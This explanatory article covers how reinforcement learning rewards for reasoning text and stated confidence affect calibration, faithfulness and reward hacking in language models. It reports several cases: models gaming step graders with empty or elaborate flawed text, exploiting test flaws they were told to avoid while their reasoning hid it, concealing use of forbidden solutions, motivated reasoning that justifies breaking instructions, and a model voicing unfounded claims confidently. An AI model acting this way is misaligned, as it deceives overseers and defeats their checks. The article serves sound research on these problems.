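# Rewarding a language model's reasoning text, and whether its self-assessments become calibrated

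## What is rewarded when a model's reasoning is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its reasoning text, or chain of thought. It contains calculations and deductions, along with comments on them such as "this step is right", "wait" and "I'm fairly confident". These comments are useful if they track how well the reasoning is going, because a user can then set aside an answer that came with real doubt, and a developer can start looking for errors where the model flagged one. If the comments are only a manner of writing, they mislead anyone who takes them at face value.

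Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a reasoning-text reward depends on the content of the written steps. Scoring the text might improve a model's comments on its own work, but it may only teach the model to write comments that score well.

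### Reinforcement learning in steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later experiments share. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) described it in *DeepSeek-R1*, training starts from a question with a known answer. The model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its own probabilities. A simple program gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, plus an equally weighted score for using the required format. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which measures it against the rest of its group:

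advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. Ignoring the format score, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to those numbers. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

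The advantage applies to the whole attempt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when an attempt is scored only at the end, every token in it gets the same credit. If one good step in the middle produces the right answer, training also reinforces the preamble and any "let me double-check" along the way, even if the check did nothing. The paper also proves that when every attempt in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all exactly zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

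An outcome reward can change the reasoning text even when no grader reads it. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" during the R1-Zero run, and their count rose five- to sevenfold. Some of that rise may be due to length, since the attempts also grew much longer. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) controls for length by counting "wait" per thousand tokens across 120 model versions. In 18 outcome-reward runs that started from models without the habit of writing "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them.

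When the starting model already used the word "Wait", training could make it more or less common. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model to open its sentences with "Wait" and then trained it on outcomes for 400 steps. Afterward, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

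They also tested whether the word "wait" signalled errors. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" followed within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the share of errors followed by "wait" from 47.1% to 73.7%, and the share of clean passages followed by it from 19.9% to 25.4%. The word became a better signal of errors but also produced more false alarms. This result comes from a single training run and one type of error, but it means that a reward for reasoning text has to beat the improvement that reinforcement learning already produces without one.

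### What changes when the grader reads the text

DeepSeek also rewarded reasoning text when training R1, the successor to R1-Zero. One reward was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, which DeepSeek added because the model kept mixing English and Chinese. This reduced the mixing but slightly lowered coding performance. A safety grader also scored the reasoning together with the answer, while the helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used no learned graders, including process reward models, which score each step, because it had seen reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

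The mechanical difference is clearest in a group where every attempt is wrong. Under an outcome reward, all 16 attempts tie and the model learns nothing. Suppose text that claims to have been checked now earns a small bonus of 0.1, and four of the 16 wrong attempts contain such a claim. The mean reward is then 0.025, the standard deviation is 0.043, and each of the four gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a right answer earned in the earlier example. Because dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small bonus, training makes four wrong solutions much more likely just for claiming to be checked. Without the division, which is the form that Mishra and colleagues analyse, the advantage falls to 0.075 but is still positive. Giving the text reward a low weight is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

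### Five kinds of evaluative language

Evaluative language is the wording a model uses to judge its own steps, plan or answer. It comes in five kinds, and the accuracy of each depends on a different fact.

| Kind | Example | What would make it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "This is definitely the only root." | Claims this strong are right nearly every time |
| Doubt | "Maybe I'm missing a case here." | Steps with such a remark fail more often than steps without one |
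| Error flag | "No, that's wrong, I dropped a minus sign." | The step contains that error |
| Claim of having checked | "I've double-checked the arithmetic." | A check took place, and it could have failed |
| Judgment of quality | "This approach is cleaner than the last one." | The approach does better by some standard that a reader can apply |

Researchers' word lists tend to focus on the middle of this table. *Steering the Teacher* (2026), for instance, sorts its markers into verification ("let me verify"), backtracking ("hold on") and hedging ("perhaps"). Announcing a check takes less work than doing one, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence as a check only if it tests something the model has already stated, so "Let me think again" does not qualify.

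Single words are a poor guide to the kind of reasoning a model is doing. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that "wait" usually opens a reconsideration if it comes before the probability of the answer jumps, but tends to introduce a re-check of something already settled if it comes after. Sentences are therefore better units to label, though using another model to label them is risky. From expert labels of 60 OLMo-3 sentences, Kou and colleagues estimated that the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training, but labels from one of their two model judges showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

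Of the five kinds, doubt is among those that reasoning training increases most, but it is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 models. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25–85% of responses and comparison models in 4–28%. Among text-only models, accuracy was 13.9 points lower when doubt was present. Much of that gap may exist because hard questions prompt more doubt, since accuracy was almost the same with and without doubt across one reasoning model's repeated attempts at the same question.

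Answers were 99.6% accurate when the model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, and 20.0% accurate when it didn't. Reasoning training barely made this match more common. The accuracy gap is probably inflated, because the judge could see the correct answer while deciding whether the certainty was warranted.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Stated confidence is the probability, or the verbal level of certainty, that a model reports for its own answer. Numbers are easier to test than phrases. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows three models that give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, with different stated confidences.

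| Answer | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | right | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| 9 | wrong | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | wrong | 20% | 70% | 100% |
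| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.127 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A's five answers at 90% are all correct, so the gap is 0.10. One of its two answers at 50% is correct, so the gap is zero. One of its three answers at 20% is correct, so the gap is 0.133. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.09.

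The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. For Model A, the five answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the two at 50% contribute 0.25 each, the right answer at 20% contributes 0.64, and the two wrong ones at 20% contribute 0.04 each. The sum is 1.27, so the average over the ten answers is 0.127. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

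AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Model A gives the right answer higher confidence in 17 of them and equal confidence in three, so its AUROC is 18.5/21, or 0.88. Random confidence scores would average 0.5.

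Model B is perfectly calibrated because it states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. It has a better ECE than Model A, but its confidence can't help anyone find the three wrong answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that a model that always states its average accuracy looks well calibrated but gives no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

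In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model that comes close to Model C. They used a plain right-or-wrong reward on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy that wrote 100% under every answer would get the same figures. The reward gave the model no incentive to do otherwise, since a lucky guess earned the same point as a well-founded answer.

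Moving from Model C to Model B improves both ECE and the Brier score without adding any information about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same in a real run, where a reward for calibration lowered ECE but AUROC did not improve. If a report of better calibration leaves out discrimination, the model may have learned only its average accuracy.

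### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Reasoning text can also be faithfully calibrated, faithful or plausible. It is faithfully calibrated when how certain it sounds matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimate internal confidence from token probabilities, the model's activations or repeated sampling. They score each step as 1 − |D − C|, where D is decisiveness (how certain the passage sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1) and C is internal confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the other two properties. Reasoning text is faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible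 when it convinces a reader.

Any one of the four can hold while the other three fail. Imagine a model that answers multiple-choice chemistry questions.

- Calibrated only: the model writes "about 70% sure" under every answer and is right on 70% of them. On repeated sampling it never wavers on some questions and wavers constantly on others, so the flat 70% misstates its internal confidence. It chooses by the wording of the options, while its text presents a calculation with a hole that any chemist would spot.
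- Faithfully calibrated only: the model picks B in ten samples out of ten and writes "certainly B". Answers like this are right 40% of the time. B came from a half-memorised answer key, and the calculation offered in its place contradicts itself by the second line.
- Faithful only: the model writes "questions like this usually have C as the answer, so it's definitely C", and that is how it chose. No reader would be persuaded. Sampled again, it picks C half the time, and its "definite" answers are right 40% of the time.
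- Plausible only: a tidy derivation ends in "checked, definitely D". The model took D from a hint in the prompt, drops it in half of the repeated samples, and is right on half of such answers.

Something similar to the last case has happened in practice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 made three unfounded claims about a research project in the same tone as the accurate figures around them. The researcher could not tell them apart by tone and noticed the problem only by tracing inconsistencies back to the source files. This was a single session, and the claims were in the model's output, not its reasoning text.

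A grader that sees only the reasoning text can most directly judge its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its output will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, similarly argues, without running an experiment, that training on reasoning text may produce models "better at sounding careful" whose actual computation is no more visible than before.

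A model can learn to sound more hesitant without becoming less confident. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model with a version fine-tuned on another model's reasoning text. With fine-tuning, decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence, estimated from activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. This change came from imitation rather than reward, and in OLMo-3 an outcome reward did make "wait" a better sign of error. Scoring the reasoning text could make the model's self-assessment informative or change only its style, and we would expect more careful-sounding text in both cases.

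## Choosing who scores the reasoning and what the scorer can see

Whether rewarding a model's reasoning text makes its self-assessments more informative depends heavily on the grader. Developers choose among four main kinds. Each evaluates different material, so the ways a model can earn a high score without reasoning better also differ.

| Grader | What it reads | What it costs | How a model can score well without better reasoning |
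|---|---|---|---|
| Check against a known result | The final answer, or the output of a program | Little, once an answer key or a set of tests exists | Guess or remember the answer, or reach it through a faulty step |
| Process reward model | The question and the steps so far | A label for every step in its training data, from people or from repeated sampling | Copy the style of high-scoring steps, or avoid any claim that could be wrong |
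| Rubric judge | The question, the response and a list of criteria | Writing the criteria, then running a language model on each attempt | Meet the wording of each criterion but not its purpose |
| Preference-trained reward model | The question and the response as a whole | Many comparisons between pairs of responses | Adopt the tone and layout that raters tended to choose |

### How each grader arrives at a score

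A check against a known result doesn't use the reasoning text, so polished wording can't raise the score. But a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such solutions false positives and sort them into six types. In one type, the "miracle step", the solution wanders and then states the correct result without deriving it. On 32 problems that they picked because a small model had solved them only by faulty reasoning, false-positive rates ranged from 14% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini, both models from 2025.

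Process reward models came out of attempts to catch this. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for mathematical word problems. A year later, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked whether each step was correct. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), Lightman's team sent annotators the convincing but wrong solutions first, to get more out of each label, and then used the trained grader to label data for smaller graders.

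Human labels are expensive, so many later process reward models are trained on labels from sampled continuations. Suppose a model has written three steps of a solution. The developer has it finish the solution eight times from that point, and six of the endings reach the right answer. The third step gets a label of 0.75, or 1 under a looser rule that accepts any success. This label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step is valid. A faulty step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, or if the endings are false positives.

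A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model that scores a response against a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version in which a single call marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics can be general or specific to one problem. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each mathematics problem, using one call per rubric. They estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of about 20 steps each.

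A preference-trained reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a rater chose one over the other. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls whenever the chosen response moves further ahead, for whatever reason. If better answers in the data also tend to sound more assured, the reward model can learn to give points for sounding assured.

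### The argument against grading text alone

The general objection to all graders that read only text has four premises:

1. The grader computes its score from the question and the text. Two attempts with identical text therefore get the same score, even if different processes produced them.
2. A model can write convincing reasoning for an answer that it reached in some other way.
3. Some wording raises the score without making the reasoning any better.
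4. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever caused the high score.

Training therefore favours whatever wording scores well, whether or not it reports the real process. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of compression, in which a grader reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score.

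Premise 1 is true by definition of any text-only grader, and premise 4 describes how reinforcement learning works. The other two need evidence.

For premise 2, Mang and colleagues had a model answer problems without writing any steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of problems where the model's written solution had contained a miracle step. Allowing 64 guesses is generous, and the link to miracle steps is only a correlation, but the model often had some access to the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

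Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained each problem's solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the book contained an unrelated solution instead, but the share of responses in which the model admitted using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

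A text-only grader does not score faithfulness itself, but its scores can still favor dishonest accounts over honest ones, as they did in the math-book experiment. Among correct responses, a reward model with 27 billion parameters gave lower average scores to those that admitted using the forbidden solution than to those that left this out. Because the grader could enforce the instruction only by judging the text, it rewarded concealment.

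### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Premise 3 matters most for evaluative language, because a model can easily write a confident phrase. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took response pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and appended a line stating a confidence score, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the response had been the worse of its original pair. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

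This preference may explain why preference training makes models overconfident. Leng and colleagues tested two models on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA before and after such training. The models' stated confidence was spread across the scale before training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

They tried two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model on extra pairs, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

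reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response with the confidence line removed, "average" is a running average of past scores, and confidence ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a response scores 1.4. Stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.72, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.08. If the response scores 0.6 instead, stating 90% confidence lowers the reward to 0.28, and stating 10% raises it to 0.92. High confidence now raises the reward only when the reward model scores the response above the average.

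The formula's adjustment is linear in confidence, so the reward is always highest when the model states either 0% or 100%, even if its honest estimate is 70%. The formula also relies on the reward model's score for the response, which may be wrong.

The results resemble the change from Model C to Model B in the earlier ten-answer table. When Llama 3 8B answered CommonsenseQA directly, ECE was 0.173 after ordinary preference training and 0.046 with the adjusted reward, while AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.582 and 0.584. The adjusted reward greatly reduced overconfidence but did not make the model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.558, still close to chance.

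Reward models differ in whether they prefer confident wording. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on legal and compliance questions. Attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini produced versions with the appropriate caveats removed but the length and structure unchanged. Six reward models scored the answer with caveats higher in 57% to 77% of pairs. The other two did so in only 21% and 40%. Training with those two would push a model to drop justified caveats, and the other six would still reward this on a sizeable minority of questions. A developer can run this sort of test on a grader before training starts.

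### What training against a step grader did

A grader that passes a test on fixed examples may still fail in training. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, first tested two families of open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, on edited solutions. Rephrasing a solution changed its score by 0.02 or less on average, so the graders seemed to ignore style. They were less reliable at catching errors in substance. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork grader's by only 0.15.

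The researchers then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on AIME competition problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the Skywork grader, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never got past 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the gain was style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

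- the original model's solutions scored 0.246
- the trained model's solutions scored 0.641
- the same trained solutions, rephrased, scored 0.472

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% came from content that the grader scored highly, but accuracy was too low for that content to have been mostly correct mathematics.

The Qwen grader, which gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, failed more simply. Within 100 training steps, the model being trained had a perfect score and zero accuracy. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake to penalize.

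This was a hard test because the model could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so training had few sound solutions to reinforce, and the reward included no check of the answer. Rewards for the form of the reasoning may be safer as a supplement to rewards for correctness. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran an automated search over reward functions, starting from rewards that already included strong correctness signals. The best addition counted lines of reasoning. The top three additions all scored the form of the reasoning and led to an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.785, compared with 0.695 for two additions that checked the answer again. Five reward functions are too few to be conclusive, but the comparison suggests that a crude text reward does less damage when correctness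 already makes up most of the reward.

### A rubric point for "justified confidence"

A rubric that looks sensible can have the same problem. For example, a rubric might have four criteria worth one point each, the last being "expresses justified confidence". The judge awards this point whenever the reasoning contains a sentence such as "I've verified each step, so I'm confident in this result." A model answers 100 questions before and after training on the rubric, and also states a numerical confidence, which no criterion mentions.

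| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Answers with the confident sentence | 20 | 95 |
| Right answers among those | 12 (60%) | 57 (60%) |
| Average score on the other three criteria | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Average total score | 2.60 | 3.35 |
| Numerical confidence | 80% on every answer | 80% on every answer |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.28 |

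The total score has risen by 0.75, all because of one confident sentence. Accuracy is the same, the numerical confidence is as badly calibrated as before, and answers with that sentence are still right 60% of the time. A developer who watched only the reward would wrongly conclude that the model was steadily improving.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and lists self-certification, where a response vouches for itself, among the biases. To detect whether a model is learning to exploit such biases, *Rubric Dropout* proposes having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap between their scores over time, so a widening gap means that the model is learning to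 suit the training judge. The method also counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet.

Suppose the stronger judge in the example has the answer key and accepts the confident sentence only on right answers. It rejects 8 of the 20 points before training and 38 of the 95 afterwards, so the gap is easy to see. But the number of points it accepts also rises, from 12 to 57, so replacing the judge would not fix the rubric. The criterion rewards confidence on right answers and does not penalize it on wrong ones, so even a perfect judge rewards a model for sounding confident everywhere. Rewards that tie confidence to correctness also penalize confidence on wrong answers.

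*Rubric Dropout* also hides a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. Repair is better for a criterion like this one, because hiding it at some steps still leaves the model rewarded for the confident sentence at the others.

### Why sound steps are harder to fake

The argument against text-only grading has a good reply, at least in mathematics. If every step follows from the one before, the solution is valid no matter how the model came up with it, so a grader that can check the steps does not need to know what happened inside the model. The easiest way for the model to earn a high score may then be to solve the problem with valid steps.

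Mang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways, one with an outcome reward and the other with a score from a small grader trained to apply Gemini's problem-specific rubrics. The grader's scores ranged from 0 to 10 and were rescaled to between 0 and 1. Some rubrics required, for example, that a solution check its conditions before dividing or justify a general rule with more than a few cases. Both versions trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems.

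The main measure was the share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. It was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and steps that ignored necessary conditions fell from 232 to 113. But errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer and more detailed solutions.

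Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training data and judged the final results, so the two models might differ only in how well their solutions fit Gemini's scoring. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of having Gemini as a teacher. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that their grader gave full marks were false positives. Even so, the result is strong evidence that rewarding reasoning text can improve the written mathematics and not just its tone.

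The results probably differ from those of Tiwari and colleagues' experiment in large part because the graders had different information. The process reward models scored every solution using only what they had learned in training, while the rubric grader was given a list of what a valid solution to the particular problem must establish. In a direct comparison by Mang and colleagues, the rubric grader detected false positives with an F1 of 0.69, against 0.38 for a process reward model. The two experiments also differed in the model, the problems and the training, so the list of criteria can't explain the whole difference in results.

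General-purpose judges can also catch bad steps, at least when no one is training a model to get past them. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step in verified mathematics solutions with a plausible but illogical rewrite. All three judges it tested caught 79.8% of these. Useful step rewards may be hard to find in other domains. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including a language model as judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and several ways of dividing the text into steps. None gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes.

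The reply is also limited because a valid derivation may not be how the model got its answer. A model that remembers the answer and then writes a correct proof gets full marks from a rubric grader. Those marks are appropriate if the user only needs the proof, but they are less reassuring to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem.

A grader can check only some of the model's evaluative language. If the model flags an error in a step, the grader can check that step, and if the model claims to have verified something, the grader can check whether the text contains the verification. But it can't check "I'm fairly confident", because a single solution doesn't show how often the model is right when it writes that.

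### Giving the grader evidence from outside the text

If the trouble is that the grader sees only text, the obvious remedy is to show it something else. Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward models a causal attribution, which is evidence about what influenced the answer. They got it in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the forbidden cue in the prompt, such as the solution in the math book.
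2. The model answers again with the cue replaced by something irrelevant.
3. If the answer changes, the researchers append a sentence to the original response admitting that it used the cue.
4. The reward model scores the response with this sentence included.

They also tried a stricter rule that adds the sentence only if the original answer matches what the cue suggests and the new one doesn't. A second task asked the model to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a person's profession. Here the cue was the profession, and the comparison prompt used a neutral word such as "person".

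The researchers used the reward models to rank responses and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the response followed the cue without admitting it and the model gave a different answer when the cue was absent. The table gives the results for the larger of their two reward models.

| What the reward model read | Unfaithful, math book | Unfaithful, pronouns |
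|---|---|---|
| No reward model (original Llama) | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Text only | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Text, plus an admission if the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Text, plus an admission under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

On the pronoun task, text-only grading made explanations clearly less faithful, and adding the attribution more than reversed this effect. On the math-book task, both effects were small, and the looser rule did not help. With the smaller reward model, however, text-only grading left unfaithfulness on the pronoun task almost unchanged at 13.2%, and adding the attribution lowered it to about 8%.

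The method needs only a second answer to each question, with no access to the model's internals. But the developer has to know in advance which cue to remove and be able to remove it cleanly. This is easy for a planted solution and much harder for an influence nobody has thought of. The method changes only the information available to the grader, unlike rewards that target faithfulness directly.

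### Reasoning toward a fixed conclusion

Reasoning can mislead a reader even when it hides no influence for an attribution to expose. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) study motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion chosen in advance, playing up the points in its favour and playing down the rest. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. The text may accurately record how the model reached its answer but mislead because the process was slanted.

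Suppose a model has learned in training to recommend immediate payments over larger delayed ones. When asked to favour patience, it writes that it recommends the immediate payment because true patience means securing certain gains first. This text is faithful but motivated if the argument led to the recommendation, and unfaithful if the model took its answer from a hint in the prompt and the argument had no effect.

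Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B on five tasks that rewarded one type of behaviour, then tested it with instructions that asked for the opposite. As training went on, the models followed the instructions less and produced more reasoning that justified not following them. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In 46 of the 50 examples that one of the researchers also rated, the two scores were within a point of each other.

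An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B then judged whether each response followed its instructions. In a growing number of cases, it correctly identified a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same response when it could also read the reasoning. The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way much less often, in at most 2 of about 60 responses.

The weaker grader did worse when it saw more text, which complicates the usual assumption that a grader should see as much of the reasoning as possible. A developer could have the grader judge each response with and without the reasoning, and look closely at the cases where the verdict changes. Some of those changes will be legitimate, since a good argument should sometimes change the verdict.

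### Pressure on the reasoning without a grader

Howe and Carroll note that penalising the content of a model's reasoning can teach the model to obscure it, and that strong penalties on undesirable thoughts have led models to stop writing them but continue the behaviour.

Pressure on the text can also come from a part of training that no one thinks of as a grader. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's wording, known as a KL penalty. The training objective is then

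average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it to keep the text readable and the training stable. But the divergence builds up token by token, so the penalty acts as a small reward for every word of reasoning that the original model would also have been likely to write.

In a small 2026 study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested how the KL penalty affects reasoning text. They trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time, in an environment with known flaws that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers described the flaws in the prompt and told the model not to use them. The models were rewarded for passing the tests, and they learned to exploit the flaws with or without the penalty. In all three runs of OLMo-3 32B, the reasoning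 text was less likely to match the model's actions with the penalty than without it. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the mismatch was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it.

The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss. The researchers' explanation is that the models could find these simple exploits without reasoning about them. The reward for passing the tests therefore didn't encourage the models to mention the exploit in their reasoning, and the penalty pulled the text back towards what the original model would have written. Applying the penalty only to the final code rather than the reasoning roughly halved the mismatch.

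The study covered only three exploits, which worked on every problem, and a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour. Exploits that take real reasoning to find might be more visible in the text. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether training has put pressure on a model's reasoning needs to check the whole training objective, not just whether a grader read the text.

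## Rewarding stated confidence against the right answer

A model's stated confidence can be scored against an answer key. The model gives an answer and a number, such as 80%, and a program scores the two together, so no grader has to judge the wording. High confidence raises the reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong, whereas a rubric point for sounding confident carries no penalty for a wrong answer.

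### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

An ordinary outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p on average, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than "I don't know". The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, q, so a model that states 100% confidence in that guess earns as much as one that states 10%.

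This reward pushes confidence neither up nor down, so nothing in the training corrects a model that already tends to write high numbers.

### Scoring rules that favour honest confidence

A proper scoring rule gives the lowest expected penalty when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The most obvious penalty, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is not proper. If p is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40. A model trained on this penalty would learn to state either 0% or 100%. The linear adjustment that Leng and colleagues used has the same flaw.

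Squaring the gap gives the Brier score, which removes the flaw. Stating 60% now costs 0.24 on average, and stating 100% costs 0.40. Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q². Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected reward:

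p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

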